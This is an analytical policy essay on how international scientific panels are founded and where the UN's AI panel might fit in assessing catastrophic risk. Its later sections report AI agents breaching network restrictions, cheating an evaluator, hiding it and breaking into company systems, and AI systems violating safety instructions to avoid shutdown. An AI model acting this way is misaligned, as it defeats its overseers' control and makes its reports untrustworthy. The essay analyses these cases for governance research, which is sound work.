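IPBES took more than seven years to create. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), participants at a Paris conference proposed consultations on a biodiversity mechanism in January 2005. France supported regional consultations until late 2007, when the organisers asked for further discussion instead of a new body. They then merged their work with a parallel UNEP effort. Governments and other interested groups met three times between 2008 and 2010. They asked UNEP to identify gaps in existing arrangements before considering a design, and only the third meeting, in Busan, recommended that the General Assembly act. After two more meetings on functions, structure and rules, governments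 founded IPBES in Panama City in April 2012. It became fully operational in January 2015 and published its first assessments in February 2016, eleven years after the Paris conference.

**The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution** began with a resolution of the UN Environment Assembly in 2022. Negotiators meant to finish by the end of 2024, but they failed to agree on a founding text that June and needed another session in Uruguay a year later. UNEP's *Contributions and pledges, 2024 budget and expenditures and proposed 2025 budget* (2024) records that donors had given or pledged $7,598,356 for the negotiations by the end of October 2024, before the last round of talks. For comparison, Carlson and colleagues put the entire annual operating budgets of the IPCC and IPBES at about $7 million each.

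Governments established the chemicals panel in June 2025 and held its first plenary in Geneva in February 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) describes how more than 700 participants spent the week arguing about rules of procedure. Without rules, the plenary could not adopt an agenda. It elected a chair and most of the bureau but could not agree on setting up a trust fund or on whether to base the secretariat in Nairobi or Geneva.

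Governments had substantive disagreements over whether expert meetings could be private, how often the plenary should meet and how easily observers could speak. Other disputes concerned who would sit on the bureau. Russia, Ukraine, Czechia and Bosnia and Herzegovina competed for Eastern Europe's two seats, and Russia opposed any vote that its candidate might lose. Colombia's proposal to borrow the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the session had wide support, but Saudi Arabia (speaking for the Asia-Pacific group), Russia, Brazil and others objected. Delegates never got to the expert committee, which is supposed to lead the panel's scientific work.

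The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the first session of the Plenary* (2026) blames the slow progress on a small group of countries that refused to advance any other work until the rules were complete. It counts 21 of 52 rules as provisionally agreed, while Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 12 of 50 as settled. The EU wanted faster progress, so its account is partisan, but most of the rules were still open by either count.

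In October 2026 representatives of 90 members attended informal talks in Bangkok, convened by the panel's chair, on the panel's rules. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announces a briefing for 14 December to help members prepare for the resumed plenary. One observer in Geneva had thought the first assessments could "very ambitiously" appear in 2030.

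A UN coordination group recommended a panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. In 2024, governments at the General Assembly invited the four agencies behind the One Health panel to establish it in 2025, using existing resources and avoiding duplication. The agencies drafted the founding documents and consulted governments on them, so member states did not have to negotiate every line in a plenary.

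The main question was how much control governments would have. Global Strategy Lab (2025) compared drafts and found that a later one let a committee of 30 independent experts make decisions. That draft was simpler than the one before it but involved governments less directly. Munoz Tellez (2025), in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)*, gives 10 December 2025 as the planned launch date, about 15 months after the invitation.

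| Panel | First formal step | Creation | Progress after that | Main sticking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | Paris conference, January 2005 | April 2012 | First assessments in February 2016 | Whether existing bodies left a gap; functions and governance |
| Chemicals, waste and pollution | UN Environment Assembly resolution, 2022 | June 2025 | Rules of procedure still unfinished in late 2026 | Voting, contested bureau seats, secretariat location, trust fund |
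| Antimicrobial resistance | UN coordination group's recommendation, 2019 | Launch planned for December 2025 | Expert committee of 30 to take decisions | Role of governments; overlap with existing work |

The panel on the effects of nuclear war started even faster. It met nine months after the General Assembly's vote and should report within three years of the vote. Like the antimicrobial panel, it relies on a small group of appointed experts. The General Assembly also chose appointed experts for its panel on AI. The slowest part of founding a panel seems to be setting up a plenary in which governments must agree on how they will make decisions.

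This counts against Bressler's design, which would have an assembly of delegates. If someone formally proposed such a panel in 2027 and it kept to the IPBES timetable, its first assessments would appear in 2038. A panel of appointed experts might publish its first report by about 2030. If governments insisted on an assembly of delegates, the General Assembly could at least write the 90% rule into the founding resolution. Otherwise the delegates would first have to agree on a voting rule with no set way to decide on it, which is close to what happened in Geneva.

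Running costs are easier to estimate. Bressler used the IPCC's 2016 budget of about $4.5 million as a guide. The more recent figure of $7 million is at least three times what a coordinating layer would cost. Neither figure includes IPCC authors' time, because they work unpaid.

### The case for a standalone panel

A standalone panel could assign a team to any hazard, whether or not another body had a mandate for it. It would regularly review very large eruptions and severe space weather, as well as engineered pathogens if it had rules for handling dangerous information. It could also assess interactions between hazards without first persuading several organisations to take part.

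A standalone panel could also compare hazards more easily. RAND's study of six hazards showed that the evidence is clearer when one team asks the same questions about each. A permanent panel could repeat the exercise every few years, so governments would learn whether a risk was growing. It could say that one hazard deserved less attention than another, which a committee of chairs would probably avoid.

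Supporters can also draw on the physicist Adrian Kent, who thinks specialists are poor judges of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that the collider could create "strangelets", hypothetical matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Two groups of physicists used the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed the Moon or large numbers of stars to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group put the limit at 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life and called it safe.

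Kent multiplied that limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a cautious society should dislike a small chance of killing everyone at least as much. The other group's first draft described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, but he believed the US government had already relied partly on the original version in letting the experiments go ahead.

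He also compared these limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an accident that would kill all 6 billion people on Earth, the same number of expected deaths gives a yearly limit of roughly one in a million billion. The limit the physicists had called safe works out at 1 in 500 million a year, about two million times as high.

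The physicists had calculated an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But he objected that they had no agreed standard for how low the bound had to be. He wanted society to set acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to be included in discussions of whether it met those limits.

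His argument doesn't apply equally to all hazard specialists. The physicists were judging an experiment that their own field wanted to run, but volcanologists have no similar stake in an eruption. If they have a bias, it may be towards making their hazard look important. The argument is strongest for people who help create a risk, such as virologists who work with dangerous pathogens or companies that build AI. A panel would still need those specialists to explain what could go wrong. It could then compare their estimates with the safety standards that governments apply elsewhere, as Kent did, and let politicians decide what is acceptable.

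### The case against

Diplomats first object that a new panel would duplicate existing work. Of the eight hazards in Bressler's list, six already have an international body that covers at least part of the subject. Only supervolcanoes and cyberattacks on infrastructure clearly lack one. Supporters can reply that existing bodies mostly don't assess the catastrophic cases. A report on climate change as a threat to civilisation would therefore not repeat the IPCC's conclusions, but the panel's experts would have to go through much of the same literature.

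They would often be the same people, too. RAND managed with one to three researchers per hazard, but a panel would need larger and more diverse teams to have authority with nearly 200 governments. Carlson and colleagues point out that unpaid authorship keeps away younger researchers and those in poorer countries, and suggest grants to cover part of authors' salaries. Bressler's rule that one of each report's two leaders must come from a developing economy would help with legitimacy, but it would be hard to apply in a field where British and American authors have written almost two thirds of the literature.

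The panel might also contradict established bodies. Suppose it reported a 2% chance that climate change would cause a worldwide collapse this century, while the IPCC declined to give a number. Governments that wanted to do nothing could quote whichever suited them. Something similar has happened with electromagnetic fields from phones and power lines. More than 100 countries have adopted the exposure guidelines of the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, but Edwards and Goh note that it faces criticism over alleged industry links and selective use of data, and that a competing commission now exists.

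Disagreement between panels can be useful if it exposes a weak assumption. A standalone panel could limit the resulting confusion by sending its drafts to the IPCC or UNSCEAR and publishing an explanation of why its conclusions differed from theirs. But that would require regular liaison with every major assessment body, which is most of what the coordinating layer would do.

### Would a panel turn catastrophic risk into a political fight?

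One critic told Bressler that a body modelled on the IPCC could make catastrophic risk as divisive as climate change. The critic argued that the IPCC had its greatest success after the Cold War, when governments were keen to cooperate, and still didn't change climate policy much. Rivalry between major powers and populist hostility to international institutions have since grown. An appeal to a panel of international experts could therefore put voters off, and the critic thought efforts led by individual countries would be safer.

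Bressler also supported national assessments. He pointed out that many people who write the US National Climate Assessment also work on IPCC reports, so each project makes the other easier. He did not think the IPCC had polarised anyone. In his experience, opponents of climate policy often stress that they accept the IPCC's main findings, because rejecting them would look unreasonable, and argue about costs and fairness instead.

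The critic answered that the problem was what such a panel represents, rather than anything the IPCC had done. The critic thought an issue whose politics are still unsettled might be better off without an institution that reminds people of climate change. But governments created IPBES in 2012 on much the same model, Bressler said, and it had not provoked a comparable fight. The critic replied that almost nobody in the United States cares about biodiversity as a national issue, so there was nothing to polarise.

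Later events fit the critic's view better. In January 2026 the US government announced its withdrawal from both the IPCC and IPBES, so low public interest did not protect IPBES. National assessments have been vulnerable too. In April 2025 the same government dismissed the team writing the next National Climate Assessment. But the critic's theory does not explain why the United States joined the chemicals panel during its February 2026 session, as the Council of the European Union records. That was a month after the US announced the other two withdrawals, so the government is apparently not always hostile to international science.

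The chemicals panel's troubles also came from a different kind of politics. Few voters had heard of it, but governments fought behind the scenes over seats, votes and money, and some delegates wondered whether the aim was to hold back research on pollution. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Global progress* had warned that without independent voices the panel risked "becoming dominated by governments and politicised", and asked for observer scientists on the expert committee. The request led to a compromise under which the committee's chair may be able to invite them.

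A small panel of appointed experts would give obstructive governments fewer procedures to exploit, but it would also be easier for governments to ignore. Of the six health panels that Edwards and Goh reviewed, the most structurally independent was the one that examined the response to COVID-19. They list the risk that nobody would take up its recommendations as one of its weaknesses. The critic's worry about distant experts would apply more strongly to a standalone panel, because no elected government would have approved any of what it published.

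## Where would the UN's scientific panel on AI fit?

The UN already has a panel of appointed experts whose findings don't need government approval, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It published its first report in July 2026, ten months after the General Assembly created it, and within three months critics were disputing its conclusions and its independence. AI overlaps with several other hazards, so the panel is harder to place in a cross-hazard design than most bodies.

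### Forty experts and no plenary

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, and Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on its terms. The UN General Assembly adopted those terms without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel produces one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It reviews existing research and may inform policy but not prescribe it.

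António Guterres chose 40 nominees for the panel from about 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's account of the meeting. China, Russia and America's main allies voted in favour. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

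The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, a much wider geographic spread than in research on catastrophic risk. A draft that the UN General Assembly considered in June 2025 allowed at most two members of any nationality, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

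The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from several other agencies. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

The panel nearly had a plenary. Before the first draft, the G77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked for one made up of government representatives. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the version of 15 May 2025, which would have created a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly. It would have met twice a year, heard progress reports and elected half of the committee that appointed the experts. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the next draft replaced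 the plenary with a yearly discussion between governments and the panel. In June the G77 and China said that they could not support the text, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The final resolution has no plenary but allows up to two discussions a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, gives the reasons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel, and a larger say in nominations. Richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Agreement was much wider on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments also distrusted the UN's agencies, which compete for mandates and donors, and wanted to limit them to administrative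 and logistical support. Oweke was on one side of this argument, but the sequence of drafts fits his account.

The panel has no plenary, so it avoided the procedural fight that has held up the chemicals panel. It first met in March 2026 and finished its report in about three months, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. But the resolution doesn't explain how the panel should set its own rules. At the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The preliminary report says only that the text reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

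Governments did set one firm limit by barring the panel from examining military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates the first explicit wording of this limit to 24 June 2025, and the UN General Assembly's July draft extended it to all of the panel's work. A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers only military uses, but it did not create a scientific panel.

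### What the panel has concluded about catastrophe

The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, including jobs, schooling and human rights, so catastrophic risk takes up only a small part of it. The panel concludes that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The two main routes it describes are novices using AI maliciously, in fields such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and finance, and humans losing control of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

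In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio states the panel's conclusion that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The panel gives no probability for either route, so governments cannot use this conclusion to compare the risk from AI with the risk from a volcanic eruption.

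The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which clear evidence of a danger from AI may come too late to act on. UNSCEAR can wait for an observed increase in disease before it attributes harm to radiation. An AI panel that applied the same test to loss of control might have nothing to report until the catastrophe happened.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released an unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines an incident between May and July at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that should have been separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts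 AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research.

Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), he says all three occurred together in a real system that summer. The panel found that stopping this incident does not show humans can control more capable agents. It again gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

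The brief covers both an observed event and an inferred risk, a distinction UNSCEAR draws. The break-in happened, and the panel can attribute it to the agents' behaviour and to weak security. The risk of a worldwide loss of control is inferred from incidents like this one, and the panel was right to keep it separate from the event itself.

### What the critics say

Some critics think the panel blames the technology for decisions that companies made. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces this to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped those words in 2023. The European Union's AI Act still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn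 and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio concedes that elsewhere in the report the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. The definition still matters, because other bodies may copy it into rules without copying the rest.

The September brief drew a similar objection. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They also object to the brief's use of human terms such as "cheat" and "sacrifice", although the panel had explained that some of these words were shorthand for observable behaviour. They think corporate liability already gives governments enough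 reason to act, without a disputed story about extinction.

Both sides see neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but they disagree about what would happen if companies fixed it. If Tucker and colleagues are right, such incidents should become rare once companies face real penalties for carelessness, whereas the panel's view implies that they will continue even at companies with good security, because more capable agents will find new loopholes. Incident reports over the next few years could help settle this. Liability is a weaker answer for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe. The panel similarly notes in the brief that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover.

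The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Oweke points out that four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies. That is only a tenth of the panel, and the ozone treaty's technology panel has long used industry experts. But the AI panel has to judge whether those companies' products are safe, a more sensitive task than judging whether a new refrigerant works.

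### Two AI reports with the same chair

At least one international body besides the UN panel assesses AI. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of reports on general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), credits more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

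| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 |
| Experts | 40, whom the Assembly appointed | More than 100 contributors under one chair |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | Appoint members; discuss the work up to twice a year | Nominate advisers |
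| Control of the text | The panel | The chair and independent experts |
| Latest main report | July 2026 | February 2026 |

The Safety Report does not recommend specific policies, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) makes clear, and the UN resolution bars the panel from doing so. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma and other points. A government that finds the same warning in both should therefore not count them as two independent opinions.

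In August 2024, before either 2026 report, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single body could meet every need. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had brought them together, and their paper was *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They described three conflicts:

- Including more governments and interest groups wins political support but slows the work.
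- Covering every topic that matters to someone makes a report less coherent.
- Relying on peer-reviewed research improves rigour but leaves out the newest information, which companies hold.

They proposed two linked reports. The UN would run a broad assessment with deep government involvement, and independent scientists would write a narrower yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested giving the UN panel a council of 40 governments, an expert committee and four working groups.

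Governments adopted the two reports but not the division of labour. They rejected a plenary, so the UN panel produces a yearly expert-led assessment, much like the Safety Report. The main differences now are that the UN panel covers a wider subject and the General Assembly appoints it. The UN also has a third source, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The Board too warns of loss of control, in a brief on AI deception published by the United Nations University.

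The 2024 argument is persuasive about speed and inclusion, and it applies even more strongly to a panel on all catastrophic risks, which would have to cover more subjects for the same governments. But it supports separate bodies only if they do different things. Having three UN-linked or government-backed sources warn of loss of control over AI, drawing on some of the same people and evidence, partly wastes the time of scarce experts.

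### Who would own a finding on AI and biology?

The risk that someone will misuse AI to create a dangerous pathogen falls under several institutions. In its preliminary report, the UN panel cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to create one, but it calls the extent of the risk "poorly understood". It also says that its mandate excludes malicious uses of biology in the military domain, so it can study criminals and terrorists but not state weapons programmes. A private group with secret help from a government would fall on the boundary.

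| Part of the question | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI adds to a non-expert's abilities | UN AI panel and the International AI Safety Report | Independent access to companies' tests |
| State weapons programmes | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention | A scientific body; the AI panel cannot fill in |
| How an outbreak would spread and whom it would harm | World Health Organization (WHO), with the One Health panel for links to animals | Regular assessment of engineered organisms |
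| Whether countries could cope | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, until its mandate ends in 2026 | An agreed successor |
| How likely the whole sequence is | Nobody | An owner |

Suppose health ministers asked how much AI had raised the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The AI panel could answer quickly, because it can consult outside experts and publish without anyone's approval. But it has no standing on outbreaks, so a health ministry might reasonably ignore its estimate of deaths. WHO has that standing but isn't set up to judge AI models. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is too small to run such a study, although the convention's members would be an important audience for it.

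The structure of the 2005 report on ozone and climate would suit this question. The AI panel would write and be responsible for the part on what AI adds, and WHO would do the same for the part on disease. A small joint group would write a third part connecting the two and sign it in their own names, so that neither the panel nor WHO had to endorse an estimate outside its field. People with security experience would check all three parts before publication, since even a finding about which safeguards are weak could help someone who intends harm.

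The joint group would also have to decide where to count engineered bioweapons in any overall total. The Lancet commission put them under the malicious use of AI. It would be better to count them under biology and list AI's contribution separately, because a pathogen needs the same medical response whoever or whatever helped to design it. But no biology body exists to keep the total up to date. The AI panel publishes every year, so it would probably take on that job by default, and the finding would then emphasise what AI models can do over what laboratories and health systems can prevent.

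### Is AI a hazard or an amplifier?

The main reason to treat AI as a hazard in its own right is the risk of losing control of it. If humans could not direct or stop a very capable system, the danger would come from the system itself. No specialist in viruses or nuclear weapons could assess that danger, and a panel that looked only at AI's effects on other hazards would miss it. Bressler's proposal and the RAND study both list AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The September brief provides some evidence for this view, although one contained incident is far from a catastrophe.

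Those who see AI mainly as an amplifier can point to the routes to harm that need the fewest assumptions. A person uses AI to attack a power grid, spread false information or make a pathogen, and the harm comes through a system that other experts already study. The 2023 UNDRR study took roughly this approach. The UN panel writes in the security chapter of its preliminary report that AI can "amplify existing threats". AI can also help reduce harm. The panel reports that AI-enabled systems already track food security in more than 90 countries, which would be useful after a volcanic winter.

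If AI is a hazard in its own right, it needs its own assessors and its own place in any comparison of hazards. This favours making the UN panel a full member of a coordinating layer, or giving AI a working group in a standalone panel. If AI matters mainly through its effects on other hazards, AI specialists would do more good inside studies of pandemics, infrastructure and food. A separate AI chapter could then be harmful if other specialists took it as permission to ignore the subject.

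Each view is right about a different route, so a panel shouldn't have to choose between them. It could give loss of control its own entry and assess misuse under the hazard that would cause the damage. This would reduce double counting but leave out some slower harms, such as a concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Somebody would have to decide whether these could become catastrophic.

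### Four possible placements

Wherever the AI panel is placed, its yearly cycle would be the first practical difficulty. Oweke puts IPCC cycles at six to seven years, so the AI panel will publish six or seven annual reports for each IPCC assessment. It needs to report that often because AI is changing quickly. A study cited in the preliminary report found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

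The panel also depends on companies for much of its evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the panel warns that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The nuclear war panel has a similar problem with military secrets. No placement would give the AI panel a legal right to see more, but the choice of placement would affect how its weaknesses are handled.

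| Placement | Yearly cycle | Company information | Members who work for AI firms | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member of a coordinating layer | The layer updates its AI chapter every year, between four-yearly synthesis reports | Shared standards require labels on findings that rest on company data | The layer keeps them off passages about their employers | US objections to the panel could spread to the whole layer |
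| Working group in a standalone panel | AI reports have to fit a longer cycle or get an exemption | Experts from other fields can challenge it directly | The new panel writes its own rules and could exclude them | Governments might gain a vote on the AI findings |
| Separate body with formal liaison | No change | Partner bodies can question it before they use it | The AI panel's own rules apply | Disputes about AI stay mostly with the AI panel |
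| Source of methods and speed | Other bodies copy its short briefs | No change | Other bodies can learn from its difficulties | Very little |

**A working group inside a standalone panel** looks like the weakest choice. It would usefully bring AI experts together with biologists and grid engineers, but most of the AI panel's mandate concerns subjects such as schooling, languages and child safety, which don't belong in a catastrophic-risk panel. Governments would have to either split the AI panel or keep it and create a second group on AI. Under Bressler's rules, 90% of delegates would also have to approve each topic and the final text. Governments spent months in 2025 arguing over a much weaker form of control and would probably reopen that argument.

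**Full membership of a coordinating layer** would leave the panel's mandate and experts unchanged. The panel could easily accept the layer's questions, since it chooses its own thematic briefs and has said it is ready to take on tasks from member states. Its September brief appeared about two months after the incident ended, while the IPCC might have to wait years for a gap in its schedule. The panel would be the layer's fastest member, but also its most politically exposed, because the US government opposes it and the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. US opposition would matter less if the layer's money came from governments that support both the layer and the panel.

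**Formal liaison** would cost less and could begin at once. The IPCC's chair already has observer status on IPBES's expert panel, and the AI panel could make similar arrangements with WHO and the nuclear war panel. Each side would name a contact, share its work plan and comment on drafts that touch on its subject. But nobody would have to write the joint finding. Liaison is a sensible start, and full membership would be better once there is a coordinating layer to join.

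**Supplying methods and speed** is compatible with all of these. Other bodies could publish short briefs between their main assessments, as the AI panel does, though Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A short brief on a large eruption could be useful within weeks, but one on the long-term effects of radiation would add little to a full evaluation.

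The AI panel can also learn from how the UN assesses other risks. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, argues in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that the panel's assessments should be repeatable, so that readers can see whether risk has risen or fallen since the previous year. She describes four approaches already in use. The UN can assess risk worldwide, as the IPCC does, or country by country, as it does for famine. Countries can also assess themselves and report to the UN, or the UN can publish data for them to analyse. National reports would help with harms that depend on local use, but they would be less useful for loss of control, because a few companies in two countries develop almost all the leading AI models. A fixed set of yearly measures, such as the number of serious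 incidents and how much outside testers could see, would be more informative for that risk.

Liaison and membership would both leave one gap. Military use of AI could make a nuclear war more likely, for instance by shortening the time leaders have to decide. The AI panel can't study military systems, and the nuclear war panel's mandate covers the effects of a war but not its likelihood. Both panels are due to report in 2027, but neither can assess that risk, however closely they cooperate, unless the General Assembly changes its mandate.
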